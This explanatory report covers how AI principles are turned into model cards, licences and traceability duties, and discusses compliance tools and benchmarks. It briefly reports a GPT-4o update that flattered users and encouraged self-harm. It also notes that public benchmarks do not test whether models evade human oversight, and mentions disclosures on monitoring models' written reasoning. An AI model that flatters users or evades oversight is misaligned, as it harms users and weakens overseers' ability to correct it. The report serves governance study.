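# Turning AI principles into model cards, licence terms and traceability duties

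## The principles, the AI supply chain and the three instruments

An AI principle is a broad statement of what artificial intelligence (AI) should be or do, such as that AI systems should be robust. It doesn't include a test for whether a system meets it. Governments, international organisations and companies have issued such statements since the late 2010s, and many share the core principles of transparency, robustness, safety and accountability. Operationalising a principle means turning it into specific requirements that one party can carry out and another can check. For AI models, the three main instruments for doing this are documents that describe a model, licences that limit its use, and records of where it came from and what it did.

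### The principle texts

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. On transparency, it asks "AI actors" to tell people in general terms what a system can and cannot do, and to make them aware when they are dealing with one. They should also explain, where feasible, the data and logic behind an output, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge it. A single principle covers robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" risks, and people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that misbehaves.

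Accountability, the last of the five OECD principles, contains the most concrete sentence in the text: "AI actors should ensure traceability, including in relation to datasets, processes and decisions". An organisation can at least keep records of these. Traceability is meant to let people analyse a system's outputs and answer inquiries about it.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The group started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them, including technical robustness and safety, transparency, and accountability.

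UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is longer and covers more. The United Nations agency for education, science and culture adopted it in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member states, according to its public summary, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The Recommendation has one short paragraph on safety and security, about preventing unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack, and several on transparency. UNESCO holds that people should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them and should be able to ask for the reasons, and that serious threats to human rights may call for developers to share code or datasets. For accountability, it wants both technical and institutional designs that let others audit and trace AI systems. It also acknowledges that principles can conflict, since more transparency may reduce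 privacy or security, and leaves the balance to be assessed case by case.

The three bodies all include traceability but place it under different principles. The EU group put it under transparency, and UNESCO put it under accountability. The OECD first put it under robustness, then moved it to accountability in 2024 as the more fitting place. The placement matters because a log that helps a bank explain a refusal to a customer may need different entries from one that helps a court find out who was at fault.

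### Why a principle settles little on its own

None of these texts is legally binding. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, UNESCO's member states apply theirs voluntarily, and the EU group only gave advice. But making the same wording binding would do little to clarify what it requires. The OECD addresses its robustness principle, for example, to "AI actors", which it defines as everyone with an active role in a system's life, from the people who collect the data to the company that runs the product. The principle sets no test of robustness, no threshold beyond the word "unreasonable", and no consequence for failure. A company that tried its model on a hundred ordinary questions and one that attacked its own model for six months could both say in good faith that they had honoured the principle.

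The OECD is aware of some of this. Its explanatory page *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes accountability, the expectation that an organisation will ensure proper functioning and be able to show it, from liability, the adverse legal result of an act or omission. The page gives audits and documentation of key decisions as ways to show proper functioning. The OECD's 2024 review found that some provisions needed clearer substance, and after revising the principles it published due diligence guidance for companies (OECD, 2026).

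*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the best-known case against relying on principles. By then at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, and reviewers had noticed that many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt therefore asked what makes principles work in medicine, and found four conditions that AI development lacks.

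The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies owe that kind of duty to shareholders. The second is centuries of professional norms, which help doctors recognise negligence in a colleague. AI developers come from many disciplines and often never see the people their systems affect. The third is a set of methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and decided cases turn "do no harm" into rules for a ward, and AI development had nothing comparable with a record of success. The fourth is sanctions, such as the loss of a doctor's licence to practise. Programmers don't need a licence.

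The third condition bears most directly on model cards, licences and logs. Philosophers call words such as "fairness" essentially contested concepts, because reasonable people disagree about their meaning for political and moral reasons. Agreement on the word hides this disagreement until somebody has to write a requirement. Mittelstadt adds that turning a principle into a norm, and the norm into a technical requirement, involves a new value judgement at each step. Consensus on the principle therefore does not carry over to the requirement, and each step needs its own justification. There are many such steps, since *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) sets out 43 requirements for model documentation alone.

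He also had some evidence on how codes affect behaviour. One study of the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, found that it had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes across professions found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect, and that codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

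Mittelstadt's comparison is a little generous to medicine, as he partly admits, because medical codes did not prevent serious abuses and reform often came only after them. His point about sanctions has dated most, since laws such as the EU AI Act now put legal duties on some developers. His point about translation has hardly dated, because a legislator who writes "appropriate level of robustness" into a statute must still choose what it means or leave that choice to someone else. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) offers a more hopeful reply, proposing audits inside companies. It accepts that principles are vague and offer little accountability, but treats them as a declared goal against which internal auditors can examine a system before release. That seems right, but it depends on someone having first decided what meeting the goal would look like.

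Mittelstadt's remedies included documentation of models and datasets, independent audits, and licences for developers of high-risk systems. Documentation and audits require someone to know what went into a model, which is difficult because few models are the work of one organisation.

### From dataset to user

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual sequence with a health app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model, and a second, the app's developer, adapts it with patient data from two unrelated hospitals. The product thus has at least four contributors, not counting the suppliers of computing power or of the original training text.

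The chain starts with a dataset. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes three parties at this stage: data creators, such as contributors to an online encyclopedia, aggregators who collect their work, and data users who train models on the collection. An aggregator who does few checks may accept data from a malicious party posing as an ordinary creator.

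The next stage is the base model. Its provider, the body that develops it and offers it under its own name, trains it on the dataset at great expense. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model if it can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. A downstream developer may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The fine-tuned model goes into an application, with a screen, instructions, filters and perhaps a connection to other software. The user, such as the doctor who reads the summary, is at the end of the chain. Patients may be affected by the summary without using the application themselves, and the transparency principles are meant for them as much as for the doctor.

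Real chains are less orderly. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop the non-profit held with the code-hosting company GitHub, stresses that some steps run in parallel, repeat or never happen, and that one company may fill several roles. Hopkins and colleagues therefore model the chain as a directed graph. Each node is a component (a dataset or a model), and an arrow runs from each component to those that depend on it. A component's parents are the nodes with arrows straight into it, and its ancestors are all the nodes with a path of arrows leading to it.

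A downstream developer who knows every ancestor in the graph up to *m* steps back cannot see interactions between ancestors further away. With *m* = 1, the health app's developer knows the base model and the hospital data that went into the app, but not the text the provider used to train the base model. If some of the hospital data also appeared in that text, the app may be overconfident on the overlap, and its developer has no reason to look for the fault.

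Inspecting the finished model does not help much, because its components blend together and different combinations can produce the same behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues also show that explanations of a model's output become less faithful as the chain grows longer and wider. This is a problem for the principle that the person at the end of the chain should receive an explanation. The developer may also be unable to undo what others did upstream. When the provider updates the base model, products built on it can break, and sometimes no downstream change will restore the old behaviour.

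Outsiders see even less of the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a large dataset of the organisations involved and the flows between them, notes that their relationships remain sparsely documented. The OECD makes AI actors accountable "based on their roles", so applying its principle first requires finding out who played which role.

### Who controls a model after release

The answer depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that capture what it has learned and define its behaviour (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and others use the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the code and training data are public. There are steps in between, and *Toward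 a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from systems that a company uses only internally to releases of weights, data and code together.

A provider that hosts its model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and adds that the provider loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The holder of the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the provider's knowledge.

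After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. The provider of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and developers who have built on the old version inherit its flaws. The same report puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, so the problem is not confined to weak or obsolete models.

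A provider may still be able to act on a model after another company fine-tunes it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models with their own legal data and sell the results as assistants for attorneys. Because OpenAI supplied the computing infrastructure as well as the base models, it can still act on the fine-tuned models, even though they carry the firms' data and serve the firms' customers.

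After a model is released with open weights, control is spread across many parties, and some copies are controlled only by their holders. Partnership on AI uses the example of sexual images that people generate of others without their consent. Providers can screen the training data, and those who adapt the model can add filters. Sites that host models can remove versions made to produce such images, application developers can build in detection and reporting, and social media platforms can limit the spread. A hosting site that also runs models for its visitors can monitor use much as a closed provider does. None of these measures reaches a copy on a private computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer then has only indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems or altered versions that others post in public.

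The choice of how to release a model also brings transparency into conflict with safety. Open weights serve transparency because independent researchers can audit the model and reproduce results without asking permission. But the OECD's safety principle calls for the means to override, repair or decommission a harmful system, and a provider gives up those means when it publishes the weights.

### Three instruments and five links

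A document gives its readers information, and it has an effect only if they act on it. The standard example is the model card, a structured document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits, data and test results. A system card is a longer report on a deployed system, including its safeguards and safety tests. The readers of model cards are often developers themselves, as Puhlfürß and colleagues point out, and they need the information to judge whether their own product will comply with the law.

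A licence sets out what people may and may not do with a model. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets them do nearly anything with it if they keep the copyright and licence notices. A behavioural-use licence allows use of the model except for listed purposes. Many developers also publish an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that may or may not be part of a binding contract.

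Records help people reconstruct what happened after something has gone wrong, whereas model cards are meant for readers at the time of release. Some records document provenance, which is the origin and history of data, a model or an output. Others log what a system did in operation.

The provider of a closed model can enforce its terms of use by cutting off access. An open-weight provider has little to rely on except the model card and the licence, and the weights file doesn't prevent a recipient from passing it on without either.

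Any of the three instruments can produce an obligation only if five links are in place. Traceability of training data is the example here, and the entries in the last column illustrate what a lawmaker or hosting site might choose.

| Link | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The aim | AI actors should ensure traceability |
| Requirement | Who must do what, and how much is enough | The provider names every dataset that supplied more than 1% of the training data |
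| Artefact | Where the result can be found | A section of the model card |
| Check | Who compares the artefact with the facts, and how | An auditor compares the section with the training files |
| Consequence | What follows from a failure | The hosting site removes the model, or a regulator fines the provider |

The second row involves the most judgement. The choice of 1% could let a provider leave out a small set of stolen medical files. The choice to require names rather than copies of the data protects trade secrets but makes the auditor's work harder. On Mittelstadt's argument, agreement about traceability cannot justify these separate choices. The last two rows depend on power and money, since an auditor needs access to the training files and a regulator needs to be able to act against the provider.

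## Breaking a principle into requirements that can be checked

Puhlfürß and colleagues derived their 43 requirements by comparing what AI ethics guidelines ask of developers with what developers write in model cards. Their study shows how to turn a principle into a list of checkable items, and how many of those items are missing from the documents developers publish.

### From guidelines to 43 requirements

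A search of five academic databases found 83 papers that set out ethical requirements for AI. The researchers drew 25 at random, five per database, and added ALTAI, a checklist that the European Commission published in 2020 for organisations to assess their own AI systems. They then selected three documentation frameworks, which are templates for describing a model or a system: the original model card, which Google researchers proposed in 2019; IBM's FactSheets, which describe a whole system; and the University of Bristol's Explainability Fact Sheets.

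To see what developers do in practice, the researchers examined three earlier studies of model cards and ten cards themselves. They chose five of the cards at random from 22 that the earlier studies had singled out as good examples. The other five belonged to models that were trending in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets.

They examined this material with thematic analysis, which involves labelling passages of text with short codes and grouping related codes into themes. In the first round, they coded the 25 papers and arrived at ten themes. In the second, they broke the codes into smaller parts, added ALTAI and the three frameworks, and reduced the themes to five. In the third, they added the model cards, turned the existing codes into sub-themes, and wrote narrower codes as requirements. They left out matters that concern only a finished system,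 such as accessibility for disabled users.

The result has four themes: reliability (12 requirements), transparency (12), empowerment (10) and beneficence (9). Each theme has three sub-themes, each with its own question. For accuracy, a sub-theme of reliability, the question is how developers ensure continuously correct output. To meet its three requirements, developers should explain the quality of their data and tests, the mechanisms that keep the model accurate over time, and the factors that influence its accuracy.

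This scheme divides accountability among liability (under empowerment), auditability (under reliability) and traceability (under transparency), rather than making it a separate theme. The division probably reflects the nature of the principle rather than an oversight, since the OECD, UNESCO and the EU's expert group had also disagreed about where traceability belongs.

Nearly all the requirements begin with "explain" or "provide". They apply to the document, so a developer can meet them even if the model performs badly. For example, a card can meet a requirement to explain how accuracy is monitored even if the monitoring method is poor.

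The list of 43 requirements is also less settled than the exact number suggests. Puhlfürß and colleagues left 58 papers unanalysed because the 25 they did analyse overlapped so much that they expected the rest to add little. Yet ALTAI alone supplied requirements that none of the 25 contained, such as a statement of how long the developer will maintain a model's safety and security, so the remaining papers may well hold more. One researcher did most of the coding in each round while another reviewed the codes and themes, and the team accepts that other people might have structured the requirements differently. The sample of ten cards is also very small, and half of them came from a list of good examples.

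### Coverage and what disappears

Coverage is the share of a list of requirements that a document addresses:

coverage = requirements the document addresses ÷ all requirements in the list

| Document | Requirements addressed, of 43 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI checklist | 34 | 79% |
| IBM FactSheets | 24 | 56% |
| Model card framework | 20 | 47% |
| Five recommended cards, together | 13 | 30% |
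| Five trending cards, together | 11 | 26% |
| Explainability Fact Sheets | 6 | 14% |

The figures overstate what a typical card covers, because a requirement counts if at least one card in the group of five addresses it. The 13 requirements counted for the recommended cards include audits and robustness measures, each of which only one of the five cards addressed. Together, the ten cards address 15 requirements and leave out the other 28. One of the 15, a reference to further documentation, appears in every card, but it was included to describe current practice and not as an ethical requirement.

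Explainability is the most striking omission. Of the 26 guidelines, 21 require an explanation of how a model generates explanations and for whom, but none of the ten cards covers this. Eight guidelines cover human oversight, meaning a person's ability to influence or override the model's predictions, and eight cover procedures for contesting and redressing harmful behaviour. Seven cover the logging of users' interactions with the model. None of the cards covers any of these topics either.

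Developers are only partly to blame, because the model card framework has no place for any of the four topics. A developer who filled in every field would still leave them out. FactSheets have room for explainability and redress, but none of the three frameworks has a place for human oversight or logs of user interaction. This gap is partly defensible in model cards, because whoever builds the application usually decides how a person can overrule it, and the provider of the base model may not know. FactSheets are supposed to describe the whole system, so the same defence does not apply to them.

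The main weakness of coverage is that it counts a topic merely mentioned as much as one backed by evidence. Puhlfürß and colleagues recorded only whether a requirement was present or absent. They counted four of the five recommended cards as providing a risk assessment, although they found that such cards mostly discuss biases and performance limits and lack a comprehensive assessment. A card can also be counted as explaining usage restrictions if it names a permissive licence, which restricts almost nothing. A graded scale would capture some of the difference between a remark and a test report, but each grade would require a judgement, so coders would probably agree less often.

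Coverage also depends on how finely someone divides the list. Bias detection is three of the 43 requirements, one each for the data, the training and the output, while the ability to override the model is only one. A card that omits bias detection therefore loses three times as much coverage as a card that omits the override. Merging the three bias requirements into one would change every percentage in the table, even though the documents would be the same.

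Coverage sets an upper limit on what readers can check, because they cannot use a card to check something that is not in it. Even the five recommended cards together leave out 70% of the list. How much of the remaining 30% readers can check depends on the evidence behind each statement.

### Robustness from principle to pass mark

The OECD's robustness principle is a useful example because people have tried to turn it into a test. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties for many systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

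Someone must first write a requirement. Puhlfürß and colleagues' version, which appears in 17 of the 26 guidelines and one of the ten cards, is that developers should explain their safety measures for increasing robustness and mitigating harm. This wording reflects a choice to separate robustness from security against outside attackers, which has its own requirement, and a choice to make developers describe their measures but not reach any level of robustness. A requirement for the model itself might be that its answers stay the same when a question contains spelling mistakes. That is much easier to test, but it leaves out most of what the OECD's phrase "adverse conditions" could mean. A spelling test would not cover the fallback plans for unexpected input that the guidelines mention under the same heading, or the frameworks' mechanisms there for warning users when their input is unsuitable.

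The requirement then needs a field in the model card. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), a tool for checking model cards against laws, includes a section on edge-case and adversarial testing, where developers describe in their own words how they tested the system on unusual or hostile input. With a free-text field, a developer can write only that testing was extensive. A stricter field could ask for the name of the test, the version of the model, the number of questions and the score. It would be harder to fill with generalities, but it would suit some systems badly and take longer to complete.

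For the test, *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) uses several existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One takes questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and adds spelling errors, changes the dialect or rephrases them. The right answers stay the same, so a robust model's score should hardly change. Contrast sets instead alter a few important words, in a film review for example, so that the right verdict changes and the model's answer should change with it. Other tests check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another.

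These tests take few resources to run and are easy to score, which is a large part of their appeal, but they may not be relevant to a particular product. The model in Hopkins and colleagues' health app could do well on all of them and still leave out a dosage when the recording is noisy.

The last step is to set a pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues scored 12 language models from 0 to 1 on robustness and predictability but did not set one, because there was no official standard to base it on. They also declined to turn the scores into verdicts on compliance. The scores ranged from 0.53 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. A pass mark of 0.70 would have let through seven of the 12 models, and one of 0.80 only two.

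They had to choose how to combine scores, and took simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. Llama 2-70B scored 0.71 for robustness and 0.41 for resilience to cyberattacks, so its score for the whole principle of robustness and safety was 0.56. A regulator who worried mainly about attackers might reasonably use 0.41 instead.

A pass mark could instead be left to expert judgement, since the word "appropriate" leaves room for it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts agree. The study used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, each about a single article of the Act. Three legal experts from a team of six scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high).

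Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts disagreed most about Article 10 (data) and Article 15 (robustness). Much of the disagreement came from two people, one consistently stricter than the others and one more lenient. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786. The team included law students, so experienced regulators might agree more. But strict and lenient readers in effect hold the same document to different standards, and a developer cannot know in advance which kind will read it.

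### Three tools that automate the translation

COMPL-AI, Compliance Cards and PASTA each automate some of these steps. They differ mainly in what they examine, which is the model itself for COMPL-AI, a set of coded facts about the model for Compliance Cards, and a written description of it for PASTA.

COMPL-AI, by Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, applies the method of the robustness example to the rest of the AI Act. It connects the Act's ethical principles to 18 technical requirements, and connects those to benchmarks where suitable ones exist. The Act's preamble lists seven principles, but the researchers set accountability aside because the Act does not define it. They also concluded that human oversight concerns the system and its social setting, and places no technical requirement on the model. They included explainability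 and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) as requirements, but found no adequate benchmark for either.

The mapping also defines words that the principles leave open. For Puhlfürß and colleagues, traceability means records of training data, modifications and user interactions. In COMPL-AI it means a watermark, a statistical pattern in generated text that lets software recognise the text as AI output. Both readings are defensible, since the Act has a separate provision on marking generated content, but a developer could fully satisfy one and fail the other.

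The 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.72 and 0.84 overall. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none complied fully with the Act, largely because developers disclosed too little about training and data. Some scores depend more on the tests than on the models. Every model scored 1 for protecting personal data because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they had to guess which personal details a model might have memorised. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none had a built-in watermark.

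This study evaluated models and offers no evidence that a court or regulator would accept the mapping. The authors warn against giving the results any legal weight. COMPL-AI's maintainers now want to extend the suite to the EU's Code of Practice, which turns the Act's duties for general-purpose models into more specific commitments.

Existing benchmarks will not be enough for that. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. They checked the sorting against a sample of 597 questions labelled by humans. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight.

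The six benchmarks were mostly general and did not include specialised tests such as the SecureBio evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so developers may still test for evasion of oversight in other ways. But the result does show that a high score on well-known public benchmarks is no evidence about whether a model would evade oversight.

*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that needs no access to the model. It uses three kinds of machine-readable card, for a project, a dataset and a model. The party with the best information fills in each card. For the health app, the two hospitals and the provider of the base model could each supply one without dealing with each other. Each card lists attributes with values from a fixed set, such as true or false. A program then applies if-then rules that encode the Act. The project card determines which rules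 apply, for instance by recording whether the project is a general-purpose model or an AI system. The program checks the dataset and model cards against those rules and predicts whether the whole project complies.

The main advantage of checking requirements with a program is speed. The European Commission estimated that reviewing the documents for certain high-risk systems would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. A program can repeat its check every time a developer tries a different dataset.

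However, the rules can only combine judgements that people have already made. If a card has a box for whether a model is appropriately robust, the person who ticks it has chosen the test and the pass mark, and the next developer in the chain sees only "true". A supplier could also tick the box dishonestly. Marino and colleagues suggested ways to verify the entries, such as scores that Hugging Face computes on its own servers and signs. They left developing these tools to future work, as well as evaluating the system's accuracy, speed and cost. The system has working code, but there is no published evidence that its predictions are right.

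Developers using PASTA describe their system in ordinary prose in one model card, which the tool checks against up to five policies: the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law, California's privacy law, Colorado's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, compares sections of the card with articles of each policy. To save money, the tool skips unrelated pairs, such as contact details and an article on risk assessment. This reduced 4,907 pairs to 2,204 in one calculation. The model scores each remaining pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical violation) and gives a written reason. A run across all five policies takes under two minutes and costs about $3.

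PASTA is the only one of the three tools whose makers compared its scores with lawyers' scores. Yang and colleagues hired three attorneys with six to ten years of practice, who scored 324 pairs drawn from the EU AI Act and the California law. The tool's violation scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the lawyers' median scores, where 1 would mean both ranked the pairs in the same order. In 94% of cases, the two scores were within one point.

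The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because minor or absent violations were common in the sample and a tool that always gave low scores would often have been close. In the more serious cases, PASTA tended to rate violations as milder than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues describe this as caution, but for a developer deciding whether to pay for legal advice, underrating a violation is more dangerous than overrating it.

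Other language models have been similarly lenient. When Marino and colleagues gave their AIReg-Bench excerpts to ten models, o3 mini scored 54% of them as more compliant than the median expert did, and 2% as less compliant. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal, and a tool like PASTA needs retesting whenever its makers change its model.

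Yang and colleagues also watched 12 AI practitioners use PASTA on their own systems. Completing the card took 28 minutes on average, and half of the participants discovered obligations they had not considered, such as registering a dataset. One said that if PASTA flagged something as a problem, they might just remove it from the documentation. Deleting the passage could remove the warning without changing the system. It could also lower the document's coverage, which is a good reason to report coverage alongside any compliance score.

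## Model cards: what they contain and what developers fill in

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced the model card, a record of one or two pages that developers would publish with each trained model. They presented it at a conference in January 2019, the date most later work gives. One of their main examples was face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered these errors only after companies had deployed the systems, because the documentation contained very little about how well a model worked, or for whom.

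### The nine sections of the original card

Mitchell and colleagues did not organise the card around AI principles, so the right-hand column of this table is an interpretation.

| Section | What the developer enters | Principle it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, how to cite it, contact address | Traceability, accountability |
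| Intended use | Intended uses, intended users, uses that are out of scope | Safety |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Fairness, robustness |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, how the developer estimated variation | Robustness |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Accountability |
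| Training data | The same details where possible | Traceability |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Fairness |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | Safety, fairness |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice to users | Transparency |

The model details are partly bookkeeping, but readers can use most of them. The version number lets them match a known bug to the right release, and the developer's name may point to a conflict of interest. The contact address is the closest thing the card has to a complaints route, although nobody has to answer the messages.

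Mitchell and colleagues drew inspiration for the out-of-scope uses field from warning labels on food and toys. One example they give is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. Of the fields in a model card, this one comes closest to the OECD's concern with foreseeable misuse. It works best for a model with a single task. The provider of a general-purpose model can't list every unwise use, and under the proposal developers can define the intended use as broadly as they like.

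In the factors section, the developer lists everything that could plausibly change the results, such as skin type, the camera or the lighting, and then the factors that the tests covered. Any factor that appears only on the first list is an untested risk. The metrics section includes the decision threshold, the score at which the model's output counts as a "yes". An accuracy figure means little without the threshold, because a filter that removes comments with a toxicity score above 0.5 makes different mistakes from one that removes those above 0.8.

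A model card has separate sections for test data and training data, and the training data section can be less detailed. Developers should name their test datasets and explain why they chose them, but Mitchell and colleagues accepted that the same detail about training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". In that case, developers should at least summarise how the training data were distributed over the relevant groups. Mitchell and colleagues also wrote that nobody should have to reveal proprietary training techniques. Traceability was therefore a weak point of the model card from the start, and training data is still among the subjects large companies disclose least about.

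### How an average hides a group

The quantitative analyses were the heart of the proposal. Suppose that a developer tests a face-detection model on 1,000 photographs, each of one person, with these invented results:

| Group | Photographs | Faces found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Darker-skinned men | 100 | 92 | 92% |
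| Darker-skinned women | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 934 | 93.4% |

A card with a single figure would give 93.4%, although the model misses two in five darker-skinned women. The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs:

0.45 × 96% + 0.40 × 95% + 0.10 × 92% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.4%

Darker-skinned women make up only 5% of the photographs, so they hardly affect the overall rate. If the model had found none of their faces, that rate would still have been 90.4%.

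Breaking the results down by one characteristic at a time helps only a little. The rate is 91% for all women and 81% for all darker-skinned people, and a reader could not tell from either figure that one group is at 60%. The card therefore has a separate field for intersectional results, which combine two or more characteristics. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the need for it with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the women hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people hired for the factories were men.

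A reader also needs the model card's description of the evaluation data to interpret the average, because the same model with the same group rates would have scored 85.8% overall if the developer had used 250 photographs of each group. With only 50 photographs of darker-skinned women, the true rate for that group could reasonably lie anywhere between about 46% and 74%, and this kind of uncertainty belongs in the metrics section.

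Developers need to know who is in the photographs to produce such a table, which can conflict with privacy. Mitchell and colleagues recommended labels people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. They also wanted privacy and legal experts to help decide which groups a developer may responsibly infer.

Developers do not have to publish a model's results for every group. Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) described software that fills in part of a card automatically, including graphs showing where performance on some groups differs from the average. The card's creator chooses which graphs to display.

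### Datasheets, FactSheets and system cards

Model cards are one of several documents with similar names. Another, the datasheet for a dataset, covers only the data. It is modelled on the datasheets that electronics manufacturers publish to show how a component performs under different test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards and datasheets to be used together, with the datasheet recording details such as who labelled the data, what instructions and pay the labellers received, and how often they agreed with each other.

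System cards, like IBM's FactSheets, cover a whole system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces system cards to Meta, whose researchers argued that documenting the model alone is not enough because risk arises from the combination of data, model and product. A typical system card covers the system's intended use, models, data, test results, and known limits and biases.

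For Hopkins and colleagues' health app, each hospital could write a datasheet, the base model's provider could write a model card, and the app's developer could write a FactSheet or system card. Only the developer's document would naturally cover the filters, the screen and the doctor's chance to correct a summary.

Companies do not use the terms "model card" and "system card" consistently. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, with long sections on safety tests. Meta has published 22 system cards that explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Microsoft calls its equivalent a Transparency Note, and Google publishes model cards alongside separate safety documents. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 but a model card for gpt-oss, which makes sense because gpt-oss is an open-weight model that anyone can build their own system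 around.

System cards are no easier to compare than model cards. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined the latest system cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for information on how well people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. All three companies had published results, but Anthropic defines and measures some of the concepts differently, so readers can't tell from the scores which company's models are easier to monitor.

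### The Hugging Face format

Most model cards are now on Hugging Face, where a card is a single text file in the same folder as the model. The file starts with a header in YAML, a simple format of labels and values that software can read. The developer can use it to list the licence (for example, "license: apache-2.0"), the languages, the training datasets and the base model. The rest of the file is ordinary text with headings, where the developer can write anything or nothing. Hugging Face offers a template with a section on bias, risks and limitations, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that this section is optional and often contains little detail.

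The header lets people search millions of models by licence or language. But almost everything Mitchell and colleagues cared about is in the free text, where programs have trouble finding it. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section headings across 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents of five leading models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

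### What developers fill in

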